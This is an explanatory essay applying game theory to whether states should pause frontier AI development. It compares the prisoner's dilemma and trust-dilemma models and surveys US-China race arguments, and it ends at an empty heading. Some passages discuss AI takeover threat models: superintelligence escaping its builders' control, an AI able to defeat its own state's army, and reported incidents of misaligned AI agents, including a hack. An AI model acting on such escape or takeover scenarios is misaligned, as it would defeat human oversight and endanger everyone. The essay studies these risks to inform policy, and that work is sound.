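# Whether states see more to gain from AI development than from restraint, and what that means for voluntary pauses

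## What a pause is, and when one counts as voluntary

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt to increasing the capabilities of frontier AI, the most capable systems in existence or under development. A government considering a pause has to compare what it expects from pausing with what it expects from continuing, and both depend on what rival governments do. This comparison became a practical matter in autumn 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development on 12 September. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering" and urged all parties to promote AI's development together, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026). On 29 September, six American companies signed a White House accord on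 AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) said the terms were for the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

### What stops, and what carries on

People use the word "pause" for policies that have quite different effects. The strictest is a halt to frontier development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking everyone to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for six months. Such a halt limits how capable new systems can be, but companies can keep selling the ones they already have. In October 2025 the institute asked for something narrower but possibly much longer: a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, until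 scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount both appeals in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Under the proposed ban, a state could keep improving ordinary commercial systems for years. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, rely on the difference between such systems and superintelligence when they argue that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to build superintelligence.

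Pacing means developing AI more slowly without setting a ceiling. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing lets training and technical progress continue but gives companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but still asked the industry to slow down. Restraint covers both pausing and pacing, and means any deliberate choice to develop frontier AI more slowly than one could.

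Delaying a model's release restrains AI development less than it appears to, because the company can still use the finished model in-house. The delay keeps the model from customers and perhaps slows imitators. In-house use matters more than it once did because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which Amodei considers the main cause of the sudden acceleration since summer 2026. A company could therefore withhold every model it made and still advance AI at full speed.

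Limits on use restrict what people may do with AI systems without restricting their development. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a related approach in their contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They want leading states and companies to agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. A government could accept such standards and give up very little of the economic gain it hopes for, which is one reason not to count its willingness to limit some uses as willingness to pause.

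### On what terms a state stops

A pause is unilateral if a state undertakes it regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic, though a company, acted in a similar way on a smaller matter when it committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for other companies to do so. It also called on governments to make its competitors follow.

In a reciprocal pause, each state holds back only while the others do. No court or inspectorate oversees it, and the only penalty for breaking it is that the other states resume development too. Such a pause therefore depends on verification, the means by which states check that others are keeping an agreement. In a binding pause, states join by consent and then accept inspection and penalties.

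Restraint can also come from a threat. In a scenario Katzke and Futerman describe, a government believes that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other military, including those with nuclear weapons. It might then attack a rival's data centres and chip factories, by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, before the rival finished building it. If a state stopped building because it feared such an attack, it would be odd to call that decision voluntary.

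The oddness arises because "voluntary" can mean either that a state enters freely or that it can leave freely. A unilateral pause is voluntary in both senses. So is a reciprocal one, since a state still chooses to make its conduct depend on another's. A binding pause is voluntary at the start but hard to leave afterwards, just as someone who freely takes out a mortgage still owes the payments. States have a particular reason to bind themselves in this way, because the same treaty binds their rivals.

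A state that stops under threat also makes a choice, in the thin sense that it prefers stopping to being bombed. Unlike a treaty member facing penalties, it never agreed to the penalty. A rough test of whether a pause is voluntary is whether the state could have refused and been no worse off than before anyone approached it. The test gives clear answers for an ultimatum and for a friendly negotiation, but not for much of what lies between. Amodei, for instance, wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while maintaining export controls. If China joined a pause partly in the hope of getting those controls lifted, it would be giving real consent under real pressure.

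Whether a pause is voluntary also depends on whether it is judged from the position of the companies or the state. The September accord is voluntary for the companies. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes it as formalised self-regulation, with a vague reference to future "laws or regulations" in case Washington later wants something tougher. (Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) If Congress turned a later version into a law that halted frontier training, the halt would be compulsory for every American laboratory but still a voluntary, unilateral pause by the United States.

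### What a government thinks it will get

In game theory, a payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player. Governments cannot observe their payoffs directly, so they act on perceived payoffs, which are what they believe outcomes would be worth. Roussel and colleagues make this explicit in their model, where players act on the danger they perceive, regardless of the actual danger.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how a wrong estimate can lead a state to the wrong choice. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as disastrous as losing control, so it builds. If the true chance of losing control is 30 percent, building is the worse option even by the government's own values, but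 the government still builds because it believes the chance is 10 percent. A state that overestimates the danger may instead give up gains it could safely have had.

Beliefs about military power can be mistaken in the same way. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically and militarily relevant mental work as well as people, will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Karl Mueller's contribution explains that even if Fearon is right, leaders may strike first because they wrongly fear that a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them.

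Analysts who write about what "China" believes or "the United States" prefers deliberately treat each state as a single actor with one ranking of outcomes. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival above everything else. Roussel and colleagues add prosperity and international position, and justify modeling only two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated in so few hands. The simplification is reasonable for a first look at why rivals race.

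It leaves out conflicting interests within a state, though. The companies that build frontier AI have their own interests, which on the day of the accord were at odds with one another and with the government's. Amodei signed and called the document "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. A defence ministry and a finance ministry may rank the same outcomes differently, and an election can replace the people in charge halfway through a pause. Voters may disagree with all of them. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It is also unclear what it means for a state to "win" a race. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence able to dominate foreign militaries would also give whoever controlled it enormous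 power at home, so an American victory might end American democracy.

### Two games that differ in one ranking

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its simplest case needs only two players with two options each. Let states A and B each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to restrain themselves or to race. There are four possible outcomes, and each state ranks them from best to worst. Here is one way of filling in the rankings:

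| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A: second-best; B: second-best | A: worst; B: best |
| **A races** | A: best; B: worst | A: third-best; B: third-best |

If B holds back, A gets its best outcome by racing and its second-best by holding back too. If B races, A gets its third-best outcome by racing and its worst by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get their third-best outcome, when each would have got its second-best if both had held back.

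This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners tempted to confess. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could move from its second-best outcome to its best by racing while the other held back. Better information would not change this, because each state needs to know only its own ranking of the outcomes. A would still race even if it knew exactly what B planned to do.

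If the top two outcomes in each state's ranking are swapped, each state prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone, perhaps because it fears losing control of what it would build.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A: best; B: best | A: worst; B: second-best |
| **A races** | A: second-best; B: worst | A: third-best; B: third-best |

A still does best to race if B races, but now does best to hold back if B holds back. Neither option is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. The second name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but may each be tempted to settle for a hare. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence has this form.

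The exchange also shows how a binding pause can work on states that begin in a prisoner's dilemma. A heavy enough penalty for racing alone makes that outcome worse than mutual restraint, which turns the first table into the second. Both states have reason to agree to the penalty beforehand, since each prefers mutual restraint to the mutual race that would otherwise follow. Neither table supports a unilateral pause, because both rank holding back alone last. To pause unilaterally, a state would have to prefer holding back alone to joining the race, perhaps because a second reckless builder makes disaster more likely. With that preference added to the trust dilemma, restraint becomes the dominant strategy.

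Some governments may see no dilemma. If a state prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, and racing is its dominant strategy, it has nothing to gain from a treaty. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a Deadlock, in which two players who cut corners do better than two who play safe. They end up jointly worse off only if the risk of disaster, which accumulates over the whole race, is high enough.

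Two-by-two tables are crude because they leave out pacing, which is what company leaders were actually asking for in 2026. They also give each state only one move, while real governments watch and respond to one another for years. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of why states fail to cooperate. It called for better models of how states enforce agreements with no authority above them.

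Even so, the tables show how mistaken perceptions can start a race that neither side wants. Suppose A and B both have the rankings of the trust dilemma, but A believes B has the rankings of the prisoner's dilemma and will race regardless. A's best reply is to race. B sees A racing and does the same, which A takes as proof that it was right about B.

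## The case that continuing pays whatever rivals do

On one view of the contest between the United States and China, each government understands the other correctly and would gain by continuing to develop AI whether or not its rival stopped, so pausing would be a mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Others have since added to it, and the version below draws on several of them.

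### The argument at full strength

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and warned that a country months behind might never catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains that states care so much about such a gap because no authority stands above them, so each guards its strength relative to the others. AI could transform that strength by automating labour and by letting one military dominate the rest. Earlier arms races were less likely to produce a permanent lead. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* recalls the battleship race between Britain and Germany after 1906, in which neither navy gained an irreversible edge. Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, makes a milder argument that does not depend on a lead being permanent, citing history to claim that nations which restrict inquiry fall behind.

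The argument also depends on a rival that will not stop. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) says China is unlikely to join a pause. He thinks the United States leads mainly because it has better access to computing power, that Beijing is determined to catch up, and that Beijing is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, has argued along similar lines. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI system in late 2022. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, from Faster, Please!, he considers a scenario in which the two countries agree to delay superintelligence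 until 2040, and finds the premise so absurd that it discredits the whole scenario.

Even a signed agreement would not help if states could cheat without anyone noticing in time. Aschenbrenner thought this kind of "breakout" would be too easy. Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, but Goldstein quotes its admission that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the inspection regimes for other technologies took decades to build.

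Game theory gives more reason to worry about cheating. States usually keep agreements that no court enforces because a state that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. But if the first state to cross some threshold of AI capability can then stop everyone else from catching up, a state that cheats and gets there first will never be punished. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because nobody can win a nuclear war in secret, whereas a state might cross an AI threshold months before its rivals knew. Hunter Ash, in a post that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that for those who fear AGI, building it is the same act as using it. A state that keeps its promise not to build AGI therefore has nothing to retaliate with.

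The danger of an accident weighs against continuing, but proponents treat it as more distant and less certain than defeat. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes strategic defeat as "immediate" and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, as "prospective". Castro goes further and says calls for a ban rest on speculation.

If all of these premises hold, a pause by one state changes who leads but does not make the world safer, because its rival builds the dangerous system anyway. A pause may even make things worse, since the states most willing to pause are probably the careful ones, and their absence leaves development to the reckless ones. Leavy (2026) states the conclusion in the title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

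The premises support two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The weaker is that no state should pause alone if its rival is certain to race, since racing is then the best reply even in a trust dilemma. The stronger is that a state should keep racing even if its rival has really stopped. Goldstein's doubts about China support only the weaker conclusion, and he still thinks a collective effort at restraint is worth making. Aschenbrenner relies on both, since he cites the incentive to race ahead and also the fear that others will act on it.

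### A formula in which a pause always costs something

Catalini and colleagues offer a simple way to reach the stronger conclusion. In their formula, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability. The rivalry coefficient ψ (psi) is a positive number that measures how much each unit of the rival's capability reduces the state's security.

In an invented example, a state that races reaches a capability of 10, and one that pauses stays at 6. If ψ is 1.5 and both race, each scores 10 − (1.5 × 10), or −5. The table gives A's score for each combination of choices. Its last column adds a shared danger that the original formula leaves out.

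| What A and B do | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1.5 | ψ = 1.5, with a shared loss of 10 if anyone races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| A races, B pauses | 7 | 1 | −9 |
| A pauses, B races | 1 | −9 | −19 |
| Both race | 5 | −5 | −15 |

In the first two columns, pausing leaves A exactly 4 points worse off, because A loses 4 points of its own capability and its choice does not affect B's. This is true whether B races or pauses, and for any value of ψ, so racing is the dominant strategy.

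Catalini and colleagues call the result a prisoner's dilemma, but with these choices the formula yields one only if ψ is greater than 1, meaning that a government dislikes a unit of its rival's capability more than it values a unit of its own. When ψ is 0.5, each side gets 5 from a mutual race and 3 from a mutual pause, so both prefer to race, a game known as Deadlock. When ψ is 1.5, each side gets −3 from a mutual pause and −5 from a mutual race, so both prefer the pause, although each would still be tempted to cheat. Oddly, intense rivalry makes a mutual pause more worthwhile, because a government that cares mainly about its own growth gains less from holding its rival back.

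Catalini and colleagues do not recommend racing. They add that making AI safer slows the growth of its capability, and conclude that competition pushes each side's safety effort down to the minimum it can get away with, below the level that would be best for the world. But the security score leaves out the harm from this reduced effort, so more capability always counts as more security, even if the state has lost control of the system.

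The last column includes that harm. Suppose that if either state races, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 100 points. Each state then has an expected loss of 10 points, even if it paused. A now gets −9 if it races while its rival pauses and −3 if both pause, so it no longer has a reason to cheat. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Racing was the better choice whatever the rival did only because the earlier payoffs left out the shared catastrophe.

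The case against pausing alone holds up better under this change. If B races, A still does worse by pausing (−19) than by racing (−15), because B's racing already exposes both to the danger. Pausing alone becomes the better choice only if a second racer adds enough danger. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent with one racer and 20 percent with two, for example, a mutual race would score −25, which is worse for A than the −19 from pausing alone.

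*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the two sides are equally likely to win and the first superintelligence settles the outcome. It also shows that Ash's point about the horror of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. A state deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares racing alone with nobody racing, and it doesn't lose to its rival in either case. Changing −19 to −1,000 in the table would make pausing alone far more frightening but would not make cheating on a mutual pause any more attractive.

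### How well the premises hold up

The most important premise is how much a state would gain by winning, because several of the other premises depend on it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out what the case for racing has to assume, including that AGI is feasible soon and that a state's security and prosperity depend on who gains a decisive advantage from it. Without such an advantage, the race would have no end point, just as there is no race for GDP, and states would have much less to fear from coming second. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also count. The usual answer is that AI will speed up its own development, so that a small lead quickly becomes a large one.

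That answer might be right, but it makes it harder to claim that accidents are the lesser worry. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all those other factors. The systems that would make a lead decisive would also be the hardest to control, so an advocate of racing cannot easily claim both that the gain is enormous and that the danger is small.

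The evidence on whether China would stop is mixed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. If so, China is not racing to build AGI, and an American government has less reason to hurry. But China might still refuse to join a pause, because a state that wants AI in every factory can keep improving its models without racing for superintelligence.

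China's answer may also depend on the offer. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to use threats to get a mutual one. Not everyone at AEI shares Pethokoukis's view. Hal Brands argues in the institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that an American slowdown has to come with serious efforts to secure Chinese restraint. Early signs from China were not encouraging. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who see both the American calls to slow down and the refusals to do so as attempts to contain China.

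Hidden cheating is a problem, though perhaps a less hopeless one than Aschenbrenner thought. Goldstein counts control of the chip supply chain among the obstacles to a pause, but because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, dominates manufacturing, the supply chain also gives inspectors an obvious place to start. The main objection is that limits on chips don't directly limit capability, so a better algorithm might let a small secret project cross the threshold. The harm depends on how far the cheat gets before others notice and resume. If the other states have kept their chips and staff, a cheat who goes unnoticed for three months gains roughly three months' progress. That is disastrous for the others only if a three-month lead is decisive, which again depends on how fast AI can improve itself.

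The argument that a winner escapes punishment has a similar gap, because it assumes that the cheat gets to enjoy winning. If the cheat might lose control of what it builds, that danger deters it even if no other state can. Uncertainty about cheating does not settle the matter in favour of racing either. A government that wants to avoid the choice it would most regret has to compare pausing while a rival secretly wins with causing an avoidable catastrophe by racing a rival that had honestly stopped. Which it would regret more depends on how bad it thinks each outcome is.

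Events have weakened the claim that defeat is the nearer and surer loss. Castro wrote in December 2025 that AI systems were tools and not autonomous threats. Ten months later, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, cited a series of incidents involving misaligned AI agents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, but military domination through superintelligence has not happened either, and both would take much stronger systems than today's. The fear of defeat, though, is immediate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere belief that an adversary is months from AGI could destabilise the international order, because rivals would act on rumours.

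Whether a pause only changes who leads also depends on how much a state slows down and how far ahead it starts. Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which amounts to a lead of several years, but that its lead in research and development is only a few months. He concludes that the United States has room to slow development, for example by capping the computing power that laboratories use for research while they continue to deploy AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a similar tenfold advantage and puts the effect of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

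These estimates support only a modest slowdown, and only by the leader. If the United States halted completely for longer than its research lead, China's models could catch up, even if the United States then had more chips to recover with. China has neither a research lead nor a chip advantage, so the case against stopping alone is stronger for China than for the United States.

### Who profits from the race story

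Some critics object more to the people making the argument than to the argument itself. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, describes how American technology companies have used the race with China to win contracts and fend off regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that the US would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer also notes that Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay. The fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

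Companies have also used the story of a race to argue for opposing policies, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Anthropic cited the race in calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

The best reply is that advocates' motives do not make the reasoning in the table false. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Bauschard attacks the race story but agrees that the United States cannot stop alone. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, whose companies had both promoted the story, called for slower development, which is hard to explain if the race was only a sales pitch. A cynic could answer that a slowdown suits companies already in front.

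The reply does not show that the information behind the reasoning is reliable. Governments depend heavily on AI companies to tell them how close AGI is and what rivals are doing, and a company that profits from alarm has a reason to exaggerate both. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI could match it only with billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

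## The case that racing works against a state's own interest

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government can accept the main premises of the case for racing and still conclude that racing would harm it. They assume, without defending either premise, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that a government that believes both should fear the race, even if it expects to win.

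### What the winner would have to survive

An advantage is decisive only if rivals cannot counter it. If AI strengthened a military gradually, rivals would notice and either build their own systems or interfere. A decisive advantage therefore has to come suddenly and be large enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman think such an advantage brings the dangers of war, loss of control of the AI, and the concentration of power at home.

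War becomes likely because a rival about to lose its deterrent has to act before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might keep the project secret, but the enormous data centres and electricity supply it needs would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win and so prefer racing to fighting, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Stopping Chinese spies from copying the American system would preserve the lead but give China more reason to attack.

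Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a race would lead to war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless activity, unless one side's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. They also expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely but would also lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control. This is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument, which assumes well-informed states, because states that underestimate the danger won't see why they should hold back.

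Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI could give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely, though they don't estimate how likely. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. To outclass all other advanced AI as well as today's militaries, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to replace control methods that had stopped working. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a system fails one.

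Aschenbrenner's answer to this was that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety work. Katzke and Futerman's analysis of war implies that this would be difficult, because a lead long enough to leave time for safety would also give the rival a reason to attack, and a race close enough to prevent an attack would leave no time for safety.

Even if a state avoids war and keeps control of its AI, its democracy would still be in danger, because the few people in charge of the system, whether in a company or a security agency, could stage a coup far more easily. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to refuse unconstitutional orders, as a soldier should, but they doubt anyone could work out how to ensure this during a fast and secret race.

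### Rulers who want to stay in power

Even a ruler who cares only about keeping power has reason to worry about losing it to a superintelligence, though one who expected to control it might not see the concentration of power as a drawback. In CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants to stay in control. Tegmark also repeats Elon Musk's account of warning Chinese officials in early 2023 that if anyone built AGI, the superintelligence would control China instead of the Communist Party. According to Tegmark, some of the officials had not thought of this, and China issued its first rules on generative AI within a month. The story is second-hand, and the timing is weak evidence that the warning caused the rules.

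*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, applies the argument to any state. A missile mainly harms its target, and the country that built it suffers only if the target retaliates. The first country to build a superintelligence would also be the first to find out whether it can be controlled, and if it loses control, it may have created a rival superior to itself. The essay contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists understood how their bomb worked and knew that its main danger was to others.

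Tegmark goes further in *The Hopium Wars*, calling the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either builds superintelligence. If governments believed this, they would hardly need a treaty, since each would refuse to build it whatever the other did. The KU Leuven essay concludes more cautiously that a moratorium can serve a state's interest if leaders think losing control would be harmful enough, and that, judging by current investment, the major powers do not yet think so.

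The main weakness of this view is that it depends on leaders recognising the danger. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which also favours restraint by everyone, accepts that the case weakens if leaders discount existential risk or believe they can control advanced AI despite experts' warnings. Katzke and Futerman offer no way to convince such leaders, because they assume that states already understand the danger. Leaders who accept the experts' figures might race anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

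### Whether anyone can win

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to assume that a state that reaches a certain level could dominate any state one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of the gap may matter more, so that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

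A state may also struggle to gain a large lead, because rivals that fell behind could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three, while keeping out the best-resourced states takes level five. AI that rapidly improved itself might still create a large lead, but it would also be harder to control, and a state that lost control of its AI would have no advantage.

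*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), published in the legal magazine *Lawfare*, argues that AI has no finish line. The space race ended with a Moon landing, but AI capabilities keep accumulating, and rivals soon copy them. A leader could make a temporary advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think politicians should tell the public if that is what they mean by winning. The two accept that self-improving AI might create a lasting lead, but only if the returns were exponential, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that.

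Arbel and Tokson start from the opposite premise to Katzke and Futerman, but both arguments weaken the case for racing. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, it is dangerous to its owner, and if it doesn't, a state has less to gain by taking risks to be first. But a state could also hope for something in between. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. A government that wants subnuclear dominance, or just faster economic growth, still has something to gain and gives its rivals less reason to attack. It also may not need the sudden leap in capability that makes AI hardest to control.

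Neither argument rules out this kind of competition. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country may seek a general technological lead, and Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having. They want AI to face the same weighing of costs and benefits as other technologies, which might justify pacing but not a general halt. It is hard to tell where ordinary competition ends. Katzke and Futerman think the largest data centres would reveal a superintelligence project, but acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could make it harder to identify.

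### From the dangers to a trust dilemma

If the dangers are as serious as Katzke and Futerman believe, each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, as in a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same ranking by starting with payoffs that an advocate of racing would accept, then adjusting them for each of their own arguments in turn. The last column below, calculated from the payoffs, shows how likely the rival must be to hold back for a state to do better by holding back too.

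| Payoffs to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Holding back is better if the rival's chance of doing so is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | never high enough |
| After counting the dangers of a mutual race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | never high enough |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | never high enough (a tie at 100%) |
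| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | above 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | above 11% |

In the bottom row, for example, if the rival holds back with probability *p*, a state earns 10*p* on average by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/9.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their numbers beyond the order, but the order is enough to show which of their arguments matters most. Making a mutual race more dangerous does not remove the temptation to race alone. If a decisive advantage is in doubt, the payoff for racing alone falls to the payoff for mutual restraint. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Only their final adjustment produces a trust dilemma, and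 it depends on cooperation having benefits of its own, such as a lower risk of war. They could have reached that result more directly by also subtracting the danger of losing control from the payoff for racing alone, since that danger, which both states share, can be enough to remove the temptation.

States that prefer restraint may still race, because racing remains an equilibrium even in a trust dilemma. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race has begun, even an enormous shared danger does not stop it. To simplify Tan's model, suppose a rival is about to deploy an AI that has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every state would lose 1,000 points. If there is no catastrophe, whoever deploys first gains 50 points and the other gets nothing. Deploying first is worth (0.7 × 50) − (0.3 × 1,000), or −265, and coming second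 is worth −300. The 35-point advantage of going first would remain even if a catastrophe took a million points from each state, because both states face the same risk of that loss whoever deploys first. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument, describing the risk as a "cost of doing business".

The result does not hold if a second racer adds enough danger of its own. It also depends on the rival being committed to racing. Tan notes that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which allows for stable restraint, the players choose before the race begins.

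Much therefore depends on whether a race to AGI is already under way. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it was not, because governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge systems and researchers still moved between countries. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a government that speeds up development because it thinks its rival is racing may start a race that was not already under way.

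Katzke and Futerman propose verification as a way out of the bad equilibrium. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat while the other keeps its word, so inspectors only have to make each side confident enough that the other is complying. The confidence required depends on the payoffs. In the table, it is three times as high with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers as with Katzke and Futerman's. Katzke and Futerman also think formal penalties may be unnecessary because the prospect of conflict may deter cheating. This is less convincing if a government conceals that it has the rankings of a prisoner's dilemma.

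A state that expects to win safely is not in a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States faces a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China builds it if the United States does not. An agreement that cut the Chinese chance to below 10 percent would reverse the American decision to build. But if American officials put their own chance of losing control at 1 percent, the agreement would have to cut the Chinese chance to below 1 percent, which would require far better inspection. Katzke and Futerman can reply that such confidence is hard to justify for a system that would suddenly surpass every military, and that war and tyranny at home would remain possible. But they have no answer to a government that has considered all three dangers and still thinks building is worth the risk.

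### Why a close race favours a truce

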